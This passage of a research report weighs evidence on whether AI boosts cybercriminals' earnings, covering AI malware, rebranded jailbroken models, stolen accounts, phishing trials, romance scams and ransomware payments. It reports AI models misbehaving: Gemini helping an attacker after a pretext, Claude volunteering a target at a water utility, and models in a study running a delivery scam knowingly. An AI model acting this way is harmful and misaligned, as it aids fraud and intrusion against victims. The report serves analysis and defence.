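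The sample may also be unusual, because careful criminals remove the traces that link a program to AI. The full title of *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (McBroom, 2026) also includes "brand abuse", which suggests that some samples merely borrowed the name of an AI product. Palo Alto Networks says that existing detection methods stop AI-written code before it runs. It sells those methods, and malware they missed would be less likely to appear in its figures.

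SC Media's *Threat actor uses AI-generated malware in network intrusion* (2026) reports that the security company Huntress found that an intruder had used an AI-written program to list the users and computers on a victim's network during a break-in on 3 June 2026. The program's title described it as "100% Working" and "FULLY FIXED", but it still had a placeholder where a server's name should have been. Its advantage was that nobody had used it before, so older antivirus products, which recognise malware by comparing it with known files, would not have recognised it.

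But the program still had to list every user on the network, which is suspicious whoever wrote it. Many newer antivirus products look for behaviour like that instead of known files. Criminals could disguise malware from older products long before ChatGPT, so one-off code saves them effort but doesn't give them a new way past better defences. In this case the intruder got in with a stolen password and took the data out with legitimate cloud software, so AI contributed only to the step in between.

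AI agents can make intruders easier to notice. *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026) describes campaigns in which attackers' agents used standard tools and left distinct traces. Google had noticed the same weakness and also found that some AI-written exploits didn't work, according to *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026). Google expects these attacks to become harder to detect as the technology improves.

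None of these sources compares AI-written malware with bought or copied malware against the same defences. A fair test would run both against several security products and record how often each succeeded and what it cost to make. Until someone publishes such a test, the evidence supports the claim that AI makes malware quicker to produce, but not that it makes malware better. Speed alone could still help a criminal who needs a new version each time a security company learns to recognise the last one.

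### What the criminal AI market sells

A web search for "hacking AI" can turn up services with price lists, login buttons and payment pages, whose operators advertise models that never refuse. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) finds that most of these products don't appear to use a model their sellers built. The sellers usually rebrand someone else's model, either a commercial one they have jailbroken or an open-weight one they have modified.

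The original WormGPT service closed in August 2023 after heavy press coverage, but other sellers kept using the name because buyers recognised it. Rapid7 says the current versions share no code with the original and are often little more than a connection to a mainstream model such as Grok or Mixtral. Xanthorox was advertised as a custom, privately hosted AI for hacking, but Google found that it ran on several commercial products, including Google's own Gemini, and shut down the accounts it could identify.

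Much of the demand is for help with fraud rather than exploits. FraudGPT, which appeared in 2023 at a few hundred dollars a month, mainly helps customers write scam messages and build fake login pages. Google found in 2025 that almost every notable AI tool on the underground forums it followed was advertised as helping with phishing. Other sellers offer fake faces, voices and documents for passing identity checks, which would help money launderers open accounts.

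Some products defraud their buyers. Rapid7 describes short-lived services on Telegram, with memberships starting at a few dozen dollars, that exist mainly to profit from the hype. The Russian-language service whose advertised virus generator did not exist fits this description. Other products provide a model with fewer restrictions, and the most expensive systems can cost thousands of dollars.

Rapid7's account supports saying that most of the market is repackaged and that some of it is fraudulent, but Rapid7 doesn't estimate either share. A repackaged product can still be useful. A beginner who can't get a model running may pay somebody who can, just as would-be users of Zeus paid for help with free software. But these sellers can't offer anything stronger than the models they resell.

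### Stolen access to the best models

Criminals can avoid the sellers by using an ordinary AI account, and a stolen one is better because somebody else pays and the activity appears under another name. Rapid7 considers the trade in stolen accounts underrated. A stolen business account may also give the thief contracts, source code and customer records that its users have uploaded.

Criminals who took over companies' AI or cloud accounts sometimes ran up more than 100,000 dollars of charges in a day, and a million in total in the worst cases, according to Matthews. Usage on that scale could support a lot of automated hacking, but resellers may also have sold the access to people who wanted a cheap chatbot. The exposed server with more than 23,800 stolen passwords and keys held some for AI services, CyberInsider reports. Google also describes a trade in shared and disposable accounts.

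A model accessed through a stolen login still refuses what it would refuse the real owner, and the AI company can still watch for suspicious requests. But a ban deters a thief less, because the thief can move on to another stolen account while the real customer tries to get theirs back.

Stolen cloud accounts may matter more in the long run. Running a large open-weight model takes expensive hardware, which has been one of the few remaining obstacles for criminals who want a model without safeguards. A criminal who controls a company's cloud account can run such a model on the company's machines at the company's expense.

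### Why 22 million downloads is a poor measure

In July 2026 ThreatDown searched Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, for labels such as "uncensored" that imply a model no longer refuses harmful requests. It found 6,644 models with these labels, which together were downloaded more than 22 million times in 30 days, according to SecurityBuzz's *Criminal AI Is Easier to Find—and Harder to Monitor*. ThreatDown's *The AI era of cybercrime has arrived* (2026) presents this as a sign that malicious AI is "moving offline", where no company can monitor it.

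The models average about 3,300 downloads each. One person can download a model many times, so the number of users is unknown, as is what they did with the models. Fiction, sexual role-play and legitimate security research are also reasons to want a model without refusals. Publishers label the models themselves, and a model may not match its label.

Removing a model's refusals doesn't make it better at hacking. If a small model can't write a working exploit, neither can an "uncensored" copy of it. Many of the models people download to run at home are small enough for an ordinary computer, which makes them much weaker than those the AI Security Institute (AISI) tested. A criminal also needs the tools that turn a model into an agent, and some idea of what to attack.

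It would be more useful to know how capable the best freely available model is than to count thousands of weak ones, because one good model is enough for criminals.

### How far open-weight models trail

In July, AISI estimated a lag of four to seven months in hacking ability, and that estimate has held up since. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Mythos 5 on simulated networks about five months after Anthropic introduced that model.

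The gap may be larger on long operations, where Irregular found that closed models did better than an earlier Kimi model. Short or easy tests may not show this difference, even though it could affect whether an intrusion succeeds.

The lag is roughly how long defenders can use a stronger model before criminals can download an equivalent one. Five months is long enough to find and fix vulnerabilities in a carefully maintained browser, but it is much less useful to an organisation that takes six weeks to install each patch and has a backlog.

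Most criminals probably won't use the best open-weight model on the day it appears, because they have to set it up, connect it to tools and learn what it does badly. Attackers were using ARTEX within weeks of its release, which suggests that this delay can be short. The ARTEX case also suggests that the people who do this preparation often share it.

### Whether safeguards slow criminals down

AI companies try to prevent misuse by having their models refuse some requests, using staff and software to watch for suspicious use, and banning accounts. The forum study found that these measures held back large-scale misuse, and in the ExploitGym tests standard protections substantially reduced the number of exploits that models produced.

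Google's records include cases where refusals worked. A Chinese group used Gemini several days a week for research and everyday programming, but Google says the model refused to help it create hacking tools that broke the company's rules. The group had to look elsewhere for that help.

Monitoring can do more damage to an attacker than a refusal. In a case Google reported in November 2025, Iranian state hackers gave Gemini a program they were working on, which contained the address of the server that controlled their malware and the key that protected its messages. Google used the information to disrupt the campaign. If the hackers had run an open-weight model on their own machine, Google would not have seen this information.

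The same report describes how Gemini refused to help an attacker linked to China with a system the attacker had broken into, then gave useful advice when the attacker tried again under a pretext. Google has since strengthened the model against this, but a security researcher and a criminal may still ask the same question, and the model can't check which of them is asking.

Claude also helped with an attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, in January 2026. The attacker had no background in industrial systems, and Claude made up for that missing knowledge. ThreatDown says that Claude identified a system connected to the utility's controls without being asked, and recommended attacking it. Claude's safeguards did not prevent the attempt, but it failed, and SecurityBuzz reports that the security company Dragos found no evidence that the attacker had reached the controls.

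Anthropic's 832 bans are evidence for both sides, because the company caught these users and cut them off, but only after Claude had helped them. Half of them had used Claude for at least 16 hacking techniques. Guru and colleagues rated each user's risk by adding scores for the threat the person posed, the model's contribution and the possible harm. The share of users rated at least medium risk rose from about 33 per cent in the first six months to 56 per cent in the second.

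This increase doesn't establish that safeguards were getting worse. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of it, and their score measures how worrying a case is, not whether an attack will succeed. They also found that technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the score (0.28). That counts somewhat against the middle view, under which skilled people should get the most from AI, but a beginner's worrying request may still not lead to a successful attack.

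Neither side can easily measure how many attacks would have happened without the safeguards, which is what matters most. AI companies see the people they catch, but they can't count those who gave up after a few refusals or moved to another model and attacked anyway. Safeguards probably work best against people with little patience or skill. Margaret Cunningham of Darktrace told SecurityBuzz that safeguards can reduce "opportunistic misuse" but are not a complete defence, which seems right because a ransomware gang that already pays developers has the money and motive to keep trying.

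### Holding the strongest models back

A company can also decide who gets a model. Anthropic restricts access to Mythos Preview, and it now sends some requests that could help either attackers or defenders through a programme that checks who is asking. Its most capable public models also block certain requests, such as those for ransomware, as they come in.

Mythos Preview gives a rough idea of how much time such restrictions can gain. Anthropic announced it in April, and the public could download a comparable open-weight model in November. Holding Mythos Preview back may have kept this level of ability from criminals for up to seven months. The delay was shorter if they misused another company's strong model in the meantime. The benefit also depends on what defenders did with the time, and most of the open-source flaws Anthropic counted were still unfixed at the end of November.

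On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models, its most capable ones, until its filters against misuse improve. The decision is too recent to have had a measurable effect on crime. It doesn't withdraw models that are already public, and its effect will depend partly on whether other companies release equally strong models with weaker protections.

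The pause would help most if it let Anthropic fix a weakness that criminals could otherwise exploit from the first day. It would help less if open-weight developers caught up before the filters improved. Defenders outside the vetted programmes also have to wait, and some of them, such as a clinic's only IT employee, may never apply for special access to a restricted model. Meanwhile, a gang can download an open-weight model such as Kimi without anyone's approval.

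## Whether AI brings criminals more money from fraud and extortion

AI could make money for criminal gangs most directly through fraud, which needs no exploit or malware. Fraud also accounted for more than $17.7 billion of the nearly $21 billion that Americans reported losing to online crime in 2025, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*.

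### Phishing emails written by models

A phishing email works better when it mentions the victim's job or interests, but finding these out takes time. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, tested whether a model could do this research. They recruited 101 people around universities, who expected targeted marketing emails, and randomly assigned them to four groups of about 25. Of those sent ordinary spam, 12 per cent clicked a link. The rate was 54 per cent both for an email from human experts and for emails that a model had researched and written alone, and 56 per cent when a person checked the model's emails first.

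Researching and writing a comparable email by hand took the team about 34 minutes per target. The model did it for about four cents.

The model's tie with the experts is less impressive because the model tailored each of its messages, while the experts wrote one for their whole group. With 25 people in each group, the true click rates could also be about 20 percentage points higher or lower than those measured.

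A much larger trial gave the experts a fairer chance. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, sent emails to 7,741 addresses at a university as part of its security training:

| Type of email | Delivered | Clicked | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same for everyone, written by a person | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |
| Same for everyone, written by a model | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
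| Personalised by a model | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Personalised by an expert | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |

(The paper gives 10.0 per cent for the third row because it divides by emails sent.)

Czybik and colleagues probably overstate the effect of personalisation by a model when they conclude that it almost triples the click rate. The model could personalise emails only for people with public information about them online, and those people also clicked on generic emails more often than others did, at an average rate of about 6 per cent. Personalisation raised that rate to somewhat less than double. The comparison is rough because it rests on about 600 people.

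Recipients clicked on the expert's emails more than twice as often as on the model's, but the expert's emails took seven minutes each. The model's took 45 seconds and cost three cents each. At those rates, an hour of the expert's work would produce about two clicks, while the model would produce about eight for less than three dollars.

Real click rates could be higher, because the recipients had received security training a week before the first emails, and criminals could use better models than the small ones tested, which run on a single graphics processor. Real rates could also be lower, because the university had set its spam filter to let the emails through, which a criminal can't arrange.

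Older people are frequent targets of fraud. In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) tested chatbot-written emails on 108 senior volunteers. Twelve of them (11 per cent) clicked on at least one of the 268 emails. This shows that such emails can work, but nobody received a human-written email for comparison, so the trial doesn't show whether AI made them more effective.

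### From a click to a loss

After someone clicks a link, the scammer gets money only if the person types in a password or card number, the scammer uses it before anybody notices, and the bank lets the payment through. None of these trials followed people that far, for ethical reasons. Reuters' *We set out to craft a phishing scam* notes that in the trial with seniors, the researchers took no money or bank details. An 85-year-old retired physician who clicked told them he had recently almost lost money to a real scam, but his bank declined the transaction.

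Heiding and colleagues tried to estimate the missing steps. In their model, the expected income from one email is p × q × m, where p is the chance that the recipient clicks, q is the chance that a click leads to a payment, and m is the size of the payment. They set m at 136 dollars, based on an industry estimate. They had no credible figure for q from crime, so they used the share of visitors who become customers on legitimate websites. The median share was 2.35 per cent, with a range of 0.6 to 7.9 per cent across industries.

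With the median and a click rate of 54 per cent, an email earns about 1.70 dollars. With the 10.4 per cent click rate from the larger trial, it earns about 33 cents, still some ten times what it costs to write. Heiding and colleagues estimate that building the system also costs 16,120 dollars in programmer time. At their own click rate, a criminal would have to email about 10,000 people to recover that, or about 54,000 if q were as low as 0.6 per cent.

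These calculations suggest that AI makes phishing profitable for people who couldn't profit from it before, but they depend heavily on q. Unlike a phishing victim, a visitor to an online shop may want to buy something, and no bank is trying to stop the sale. The paper acknowledges that its calculation also overstates the profit because it leaves out the time a criminal spends turning a click into money. Herley considers that last stage the real limit because money mules are scarce.

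### Conversations that last for weeks

The most lucrative scams take far more work than sending one email. In romance-baiting, a scammer befriends somebody over weeks or months and steers them towards a fake cryptocurrency investment. Criminal syndicates run many of these scams from guarded compounds in South-East Asia, using workers they have trafficked. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders, most of them low-level workers who had survived trafficking.

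In one scam division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87 per cent of the staff found victims and gained their trust, mostly by text message and from scripts. The rest managed the operation, extracted the money and laundered it. People often cite the 87 per cent figure as the reason to expect automation, but it comes from a single division.

Syndicates were already using AI to help these workers. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards said their operations used ChatGPT every day, mainly to translate, polish the tone of messages and draft replies. Most also described short video calls using face-swapping, whereas Hughes and colleagues had found no real discussion of successful video fraud on the open forums.

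None of the insiders reported a fully automated scam. They said the main obstacle was cost, because forced labour was still cheaper than paying for a model. Falling model prices will weaken that obstacle, and so would police raids on the compounds, because scammers can use a model without housing workers.

Gressel and colleagues also tested whether a model could gain people's trust. For seven days, 22 volunteers exchanged messages with a person and a model, believing both were human. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. Ten volunteers did so for the model and four for the human. The volunteers also reported trusting the model more and sent it most of their messages.

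The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, so an experienced scammer might have done better. The two partners also recommended different apps, a puzzle game and a productivity tool, and some people may have preferred the productivity tool. With so few volunteers, that preference could account for much of the gap. The experiment still suggests that victims would not quickly notice they were dealing with a machine.

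Installing a free app is a much smaller step than handing over one's savings. In the real scams, once a victim trusts them, low-level workers pass the victim to a senior specialist, who handles the money. Insiders consistently said this stage was too important to automate, because one mistake could waste weeks of work. Hughes and colleagues similarly found that automated chats run by smaller-scale romance scammers still needed a lot of human review.

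Models might make a bigger difference to scams that take only a few dollars at a time, which earn too little to pay for trained staff. *"I Do Intend to Deliver"* (2026) had ten models play a seller who offers a free item online and asks the buyer to pay for delivery. It found, across 1,200 simulated conversations, that the models would run the scam without any special effort to get round their safeguards. In 133 conversations, a model identified the exchange as a scam and took the money anyway. The buyers were also simulated, so the study measured whether models would run the scam, not how many real people would pay.

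In *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, AISI's Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026) tested models on more complicated frauds, including romance scams, impersonating a chief executive and identity theft, and found that the models gave limited help. However, a syndicate already knows how to run its scam and mainly wants someone to talk to the victims.

### What the official loss figures count

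The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) collects reports of online crime from the American public. Its latest annual report, for 2025, was the first to count AI separately. PPC Land gives the totals:

| | All complaints | Complaints that refer to AI | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 1,008,597 | 22,364 | 2.2% |
| Reported losses | $20.9 billion | $893 million | 4.3% |

Total losses rose by 26 per cent in a year, while complaints rose by 17 per cent. Investment fraud accounted for 632 million dollars in losses from complaints that referred to AI, more than all other types of crime combined. It cost victims 8.6 billion dollars altogether.

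The FBI's figures for AI-assisted fraud depend on whether victims noticed the AI. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that the bureau warned its figures may be too low, and for romance-baiting they almost certainly are. A victim who received messages translated by ChatGPT would have no reason to mention AI. Some complaints could also be wrongly counted as AI-assisted. A victim may assume that a convincing voice was a deepfake, or may have lost money to a scheme that used no AI but falsely promised profits from AI trading.

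The total is also incomplete because many victims never report their losses. The US Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, estimated that fraud could have cost Americans as much as 195.9 billion dollars in 2024, including unreported cases, according to *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (2026). That is several times any reported total, so an error of a few hundred million dollars in the AI figure matters less than the size of the unreported losses.

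*AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) cites estimates that online scams and related fraud cost the British economy about 14.7 billion pounds a year, and that individuals lose nearly 1.3 billion pounds to payment fraud and scams. Both totals include fraud committed without AI, so they don't show how much AI adds. The study also found AI-generated posts that misused the name of Martin Lewis, a well-known financial expert, to promote a trading platform. It classified these posts by their potential to cause losses but did not establish whether anyone had paid.

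More scam attempts may not produce proportionally more victims. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) examined deepfake investment scams and found signs that people's exposure to them was growing at least as fast as the number of successful scams. If exposure is growing faster, scammers are getting less from each attempt, as we would expect when attempts cost them almost nothing.

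### Scam operations that pay AI vendors

Cryptocurrency payments are public, so analysts can compare scams without relying on victims' memories. Chainalysis, which traces these payments, identified scam operations with payment links to sellers of AI tools. These operations took an average of $3.2 million each, compared with $719,000 for the others, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Impersonation Fraud Drives Record $17bn in Crypto Losses*.

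That is about 4.5 times as much money, but the operations with AI links also made about nine times as many transfers, 35.1 a day against 3.89, according to The Next Web's *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud*. They therefore earned only about half as much per transfer. The article concludes that AI lets the same operation reach more people and persuade more of them, but these figures don't support the claim about persuasion.

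They don't clearly support the first half either, because large operations may be more likely to buy AI tools. Suppose there are 15 large scam operations that take 5 million dollars each and 85 small ones that take 500,000 each, and that AI makes no difference to how much any of them takes. If 12 of the large operations and 8 of the small ones buy AI tools, the buyers average 3.2 million dollars, almost five times the average of about 670,000 for the rest.

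Larger operations are also easier to link to an AI seller, because each extra transfer is another chance for analysts to spot a connection. An operation that pays for ChatGPT by bank card would leave no such link and would count as a scam without AI. That error could hide some of AI's benefit, so the comparison could either overstate or understate it. Comparing each operation's income before and after it first paid an AI seller would be much more informative.

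ForkLog reports that Chainalysis recorded about 14 billion dollars of cryptocurrency scam income for 2025 and expected the figure to pass 17 billion as it identified more of the criminals' accounts. The 2024 figure started at 9.9 billion and later rose to 12 billion. Income therefore grew by about 40 per cent, whether we compare the two initial figures or the 2024 revision with the total expected for 2025. The average loss rose much more, from 782 to 2,764 dollars. If the income and average-loss figures cover the same scams, the number of losses fell by more than half. Scammers would then have earned more by taking larger sums from fewer people, which isn't what we would expect if AI's main effect were to let them reach many more victims. More convincing scams or a choice of richer targets would better explain the change.

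### More ransomware victims, fewer who pay

Better phishing could also help extortion gangs. Sophos (2026) surveyed 2,158 organisations hit by ransomware in the previous year, and half said the attack began with a malicious email or phishing. Only 18 per cent blamed an exploited vulnerability, down 14 percentage points in a year. The true shares for ransomware are uncertain, because victims can be wrong about how an intruder got in, and Verizon found that exploits were the most common way in across all kinds of breach. If the survey is roughly right, a model that writes good emails may be as useful to a ransomware affiliate as one that writes exploits.

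Ransomware gangs have not had trouble breaking in lately, however. The number of victims they claimed rose by 50 per cent in 2025, the most active year on record, but the ransoms that Chainalysis could trace fell by 8 per cent, from 892 million dollars to 820 million, according to BeInCrypto. Chainalysis expects to find more payments and thinks the 2025 total could pass 900 million. Even then, the gangs would have made about the same money as the year before from 50 per cent more claimed victims.

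The main reason is that most victims now refuse to pay. The share who paid fell from 78.9 per cent in 2022 to 72.2 per cent in 2023, 63.8 per cent in 2024 and 28.8 per cent in 2025, according to Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low*. Chainalysis attributes this to better help for victims after an attack, stricter regulators and police action against the gangs, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%*.

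The victims who paid seem to have paid more. If the number of victims rose by half while the share who paid fell by more than half, the number of payers fell by about a third, and the average payment must have risen by about a third to keep the total nearly level. The median payment rose far more, by 368 per cent to nearly 60,000 dollars, which suggests that many small payments disappeared. Verizon reported a falling median, but from a different set of victims.

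A drop from 64 to 29 per cent in one year is so sharp that some of it may be due to how victims were counted. The number of victims comes from the gangs' own claims, and gangs have reasons to exaggerate. If they listed more companies that they had barely affected, or had already extorted once, the number of victims would appear to rise and the share who paid would appear to fall, even if companies were just as willing to pay as before. The total paid is more reliable because it doesn't depend on those claims.

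The number of victims stayed high in 2026, although trackers disagree about whether it was still growing. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* counted 6,256 in the first half of the year, 45 per cent more than in the first half of 2025. Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware Q1 2026* counted 2,122 in the first three months, which was 12.2 per cent below the previous quarter's record and the second-highest total for a first quarter. The counts may differ because most of the growth came in the spring or because the two companies watch different websites.

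Alongside its count, Flashpoint reports that total ransom payments fell 8 per cent and that 28 per cent of victims paid. These figures match Chainalysis's results for 2025 so closely that they are probably the same ones, and so give no independent evidence about 2026. The payment data therefore end before Mythos Preview and the agent attacks of 2026, and nobody can yet compare this year's attacks with this year's ransoms.

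### A gang too busy to collect

In October 2026, a ransomware gang reportedly told a victim who wanted to pay, "We are too busy currently. Please wait patiently." The exchange appears in Claims Journal's *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026), which carries a Reuters report.

Reuters heard this from Guy Segal, chief executive of the Israeli security company Sygnia. The victim appears to be an American firm that asked Sygnia for help on 29 October. Sygnia turned the firm away because its own staff were overworked, so the account is probably second-hand. It also concerns only one gang, which may have had other reasons to stall, such as a quarrel between members or a police investigation.

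If Segal's account is right, it is an example of a limit moving from one part of the crime to another. Suppose a gang's agents bring in 30 new victims a month, but its negotiators can settle only 20 cases. After six months, 60 victims are waiting. Some will restore their systems from backups while they wait and decide not to pay, so the extra break-ins earn less than the earlier ones. Romance-baiting syndicates have a similar problem, because adding machines to chat with victims doesn't give them more of the senior specialists who take the money.

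Gangs could hire more negotiators or let a model negotiate. The criminal whom Anthropic caught in 2025 already used an agent to suggest ransom amounts and write threats. Models handle conversation well, and negotiation is mostly conversation, so we shouldn't expect this limit to last for years. But a gang may hesitate to trust a model with a million-dollar ransom, as the syndicates hesitate to let one close a deal.

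The same report has better evidence that attacks increased that month. Reuters surveyed 16 firms that respond to break-ins, insure against them or make security products, and most reported dramatic increases. Cisco's count of incidents was more than double its 2026 average, and Kroll's was 72 per cent higher than a year earlier. However, Sophos and Huntress saw no increase over the previous October, and at Rapid7 severe incidents stayed level while minor ones multiplied. Criminals probably don't earn much from extra break-ins that never become serious.

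Defenders' staff shortages could still help the gangs. Sygnia turned away as many victims on 29 October as it had between January and June. If better help after attacks is one reason fewer victims pay, a shortage of that help could push the share who pay back up. This could make the end of 2026 more profitable for gangs than 2025, even if their negotiators can't keep up.

### Taking money without asking the victim

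Criminals who can send a company's money directly don't need a negotiator. In November 2026 the Indian government's computer emergency team, CERT-In, warned that attackers using AI had caused unauthorised payments at banks, other financial firms and companies that handle government-linked payments. The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026) reports that the attackers altered business records or approvals, and the firms' own systems then sent the money as if the payments were genuine.

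In an earlier notice on a financially motivated campaign against Indian organisations, CERT-In said that AI agents had cut the time from first access to final impact from days to a few hours. Speed matters more in this kind of campaign than in extortion, because the attacker has to finish before somebody checks the accounts. A ransomware attacker gains little from breaking in two days faster if the victim then takes three weeks to decide whether to pay.

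CERT-In did not say how much money went missing or who took it. Another Indian agency, which coordinates work against cybercrime, described the unauthorised transactions as "multi-crore". A crore is 10 million rupees, or roughly 100,000 dollars, so the total could be anywhere from a few hundred thousand dollars to many millions. The warning is good evidence that such attacks have made money, but we can't tell from it whether criminals made more than they would have without AI.

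On 29 October, hackers stole 6 billion dollars from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, according to Claims Journal, the largest sum criminals are known to have taken that autumn. That is more than seven times all the ransoms that Chainalysis had traced for 2025. The article lists the theft among breaches that people attribute to AI tools but doesn't explain what AI contributed. A theft this large could outweigh every other change in criminals' income in 2026. If AI turned out to be essential to it, the case that money limits automated crime would look much weaker.

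Thieves still have to launder what they steal, but this may limit them less than the shortage of money mules suggests, at least for cryptocurrency. Gressel and colleagues cite an estimate that criminals laundered more than 75 billion dollars through accounts linked to scams in four years. Spending 6 billion dollars from one closely watched theft would be harder than spending the same amount from thousands of small scams, because exchanges and investigators worldwide know which coins to look for.

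Ransomware attacks had increased by the end of 2025, but income from them had not. Income from fraud did rise, and AI probably contributed, since the syndicates use ChatGPT every day and presumably find it useful. How much it contributed is unknown, because the FBI counts only cases where victims notice the AI, and Chainalysis's comparison can't separate the effect of AI from the effect of size. The figures for 2026 will be a better test. Chainalysis published its scam total for 2025 in mid-January 2026, so the first estimates that include the autumn's attacks may be only weeks away.

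## How the uplift is estimated and why estimates differ

Researchers can't observe what criminals would have earned in 2025 without AI, so they have to estimate uplift using arithmetic, expert judgement or surveys. They often aren't estimating the same thing. A twofold uplift may mean that a gang works twice as fast, that yearly losses double, or only that AI played some part in twice as many attacks.

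### Speeding up part of a job

The simplest estimate starts from working time. Suppose a model can do a share p of the work in an attack, and does that share s times as fast as a person. If the whole job used to take one unit of time, the human part still takes 1 − p and the automated part now takes p/s. The overall speed-up, S, is the old time divided by the new:

S = 1/((1 − p) + p/s)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much faster a program runs when only part of it can be sped up.

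Suppose a hypothetical gang's attack used to take 100 hours of human work, and a model works ten times as fast as a person (s = 10). If the gang can automate a fifth of the work (p = 0.2), its people still spend 80 hours and the model spends 2, so the gang works 1.22 times as fast as before. If it can automate four fifths (p = 0.8), its people spend 20 hours and the model spends 8, so the gang works 3.57 times as fast.

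A better model would hardly help the first gang. Even if the automated part took no time at all, the gang would still need 80 hours, so it would work only 1.25 times as fast. The second gang could work at most 5 times as fast. Much of the disagreement between the criminologists and those who expect automation to take over is therefore about p. If writing exploits is a small part of a gang's work, even an excellent exploit writer changes little. If agents can also do nearly all of the rest, p approaches 1. At p = 0.99, the gang works about nine times as fast.

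The formula covers one job from start to finish, so it leaves out the gain from running agents in parallel. While the second gang's model works for 8 hours, its people can start on another victim. If they always have another victim ready, each attack takes only 20 hours of their time, and they can handle five times as many attacks as before. At p = 0.99 they could handle a hundred times as many. The gain from running many agents at once is small when people do most of the work and becomes very large as their share approaches zero. But supervising agents also takes human time, and the professional testers who used an agent had to step in about 57 times each.

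New entrants don't fit the formula either. Someone who couldn't carry out an attack before AI has no earlier completion time to compare with the new one, which is one reason RAND also counted how many people in its trial finished. A hundred newly capable beginners would increase the number of attacks without making any existing gang faster.

Defenders can also cancel the gain. If companies react to faster attacks by patching sooner and watching their networks more closely, the second gang may make 3.57 times as many attempts but succeed in a smaller share of them. If its success rate fell to 28 per cent of what it was, the gang would gain nothing.

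### Who becomes worth attacking

Working faster makes money only if the attacks are profitable. Herley's condition was that the average gain from all attempts has to exceed the cost. The average gain is the chance of success times the payment. If a criminal has a 1 per cent chance of getting 10,000 dollars from a small firm, the attempt is worth 100 dollars on average, and anyone who puts in more than 100 dollars' worth of effort will lose money in the long run.

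When the cost falls, smaller victims come into range. With the chance of success fixed at 1 per cent:

| Cost of one attempt | Smallest payment that makes it worthwhile |
|---|---|
| $1,000 | $100,000 |
| $100 | $10,000 |
| $10 | $1,000 |
| $1 | $100 |

A village clinic that could pay at most 5,000 dollars is not worth attacking when each attempt costs 1,000 dollars, but it is a good target when an attempt costs 10 dollars. Small organisations far outnumber large ones, so the lower rows probably add a great many potential victims.

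The table leaves out the cost of collecting payment. Suppose negotiating with each paying victim and laundering the money costs 500 dollars. The smallest worthwhile payment is then the cost of an attempt divided by the chance of success, plus 500 dollars. At 1 dollar an attempt, this raises the smallest worthwhile payment from 100 dollars to 600. Even if attempts were free, attacking a victim who had only 400 dollars would lose money. This example quantifies the criminologists' argument about other limits.

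Breaking in may already be the cheaper part of some attacks. On AISI's simulated networks, the open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about $42 per successful attack. If real networks were as easy to break into and three in ten victims paid, a gang would spend about $140 on the model per ransom. The true cost per ransom is probably higher, because real networks are often harder to break into and somebody has to choose the targets.

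### Which stages of an attack cost the most

In early 2025, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* that the main danger from advanced AI is a steep fall in the time, money or skill needed for stages of an attack that used to require a lot of it. They proposed measuring this fall across a basket of typical attacks, as statisticians measure inflation with a basket of goods.

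The researchers studied more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, drawn from Google's records, and selected seven types of attack, including phishing, malware and zero-days. They then asked ten of Google's offensive security experts to assess 13 well-known attacks from 2010 onwards. Each expert took two attacks and estimated how many days of work and how much money a typical Google security expert would need for each stage without AI. The experts could revise their estimates after colleagues commented on them. The researchers valued a year of work at 500,000 dollars and defined a bottleneck as any stage that made up at least a tenth of an attack's total cost.

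| Stage | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance (studying the target) | 7 | 19% |
| Weaponisation (preparing the malware or exploit) | 9 | 36% |
| Delivery | 4 | 8% |
| Exploitation | 4 | 10% |
| Installation | 2 | 3% |
| Command and control (directing the malware remotely) | 3 | 6% |
| Actions on objectives (such as copying data) | 5 | 18% |

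If cost is roughly proportional to working time, these shares can be used as p in the speed-up formula. A model that did the weaponisation ten times as fast would make the whole attack about 1.5 times as fast. If it also did the reconnaissance ten times as fast, the whole attack would be about twice as fast.

Even that may be too high for ordinary crime. The team picked attacks that did, or could have done, exceptional harm, including Stuxnet, which sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme, and several espionage operations by states. Weaponisation cost 206,700 dollars on average, whereas a ransomware affiliate rents the malware. The stages also don't cover laundering a ransom. And with so few cases, a single one can change an average greatly. Without the SolarWinds espionage campaign, the average cost of the last stage falls from 525,000 dollars to 16,500.

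Rodriguez and colleagues then tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 hacking challenges that matched the bottlenecks. The model solved 11, including 40 per cent of those on staying hidden and about 6 per cent of those on exploiting vulnerabilities. The team concluded that AI at the time mainly added speed and scale. Those scores are long out of date, and the pattern has reversed, since Irregular found GPT-6 Astra much stronger at exploiting vulnerabilities than at staying hidden. The list of bottlenecks should stay useful for longer. The method shows where attackers' costs could fall, but it does not forecast how many more attacks or losses would follow.

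### From test scores to yearly losses

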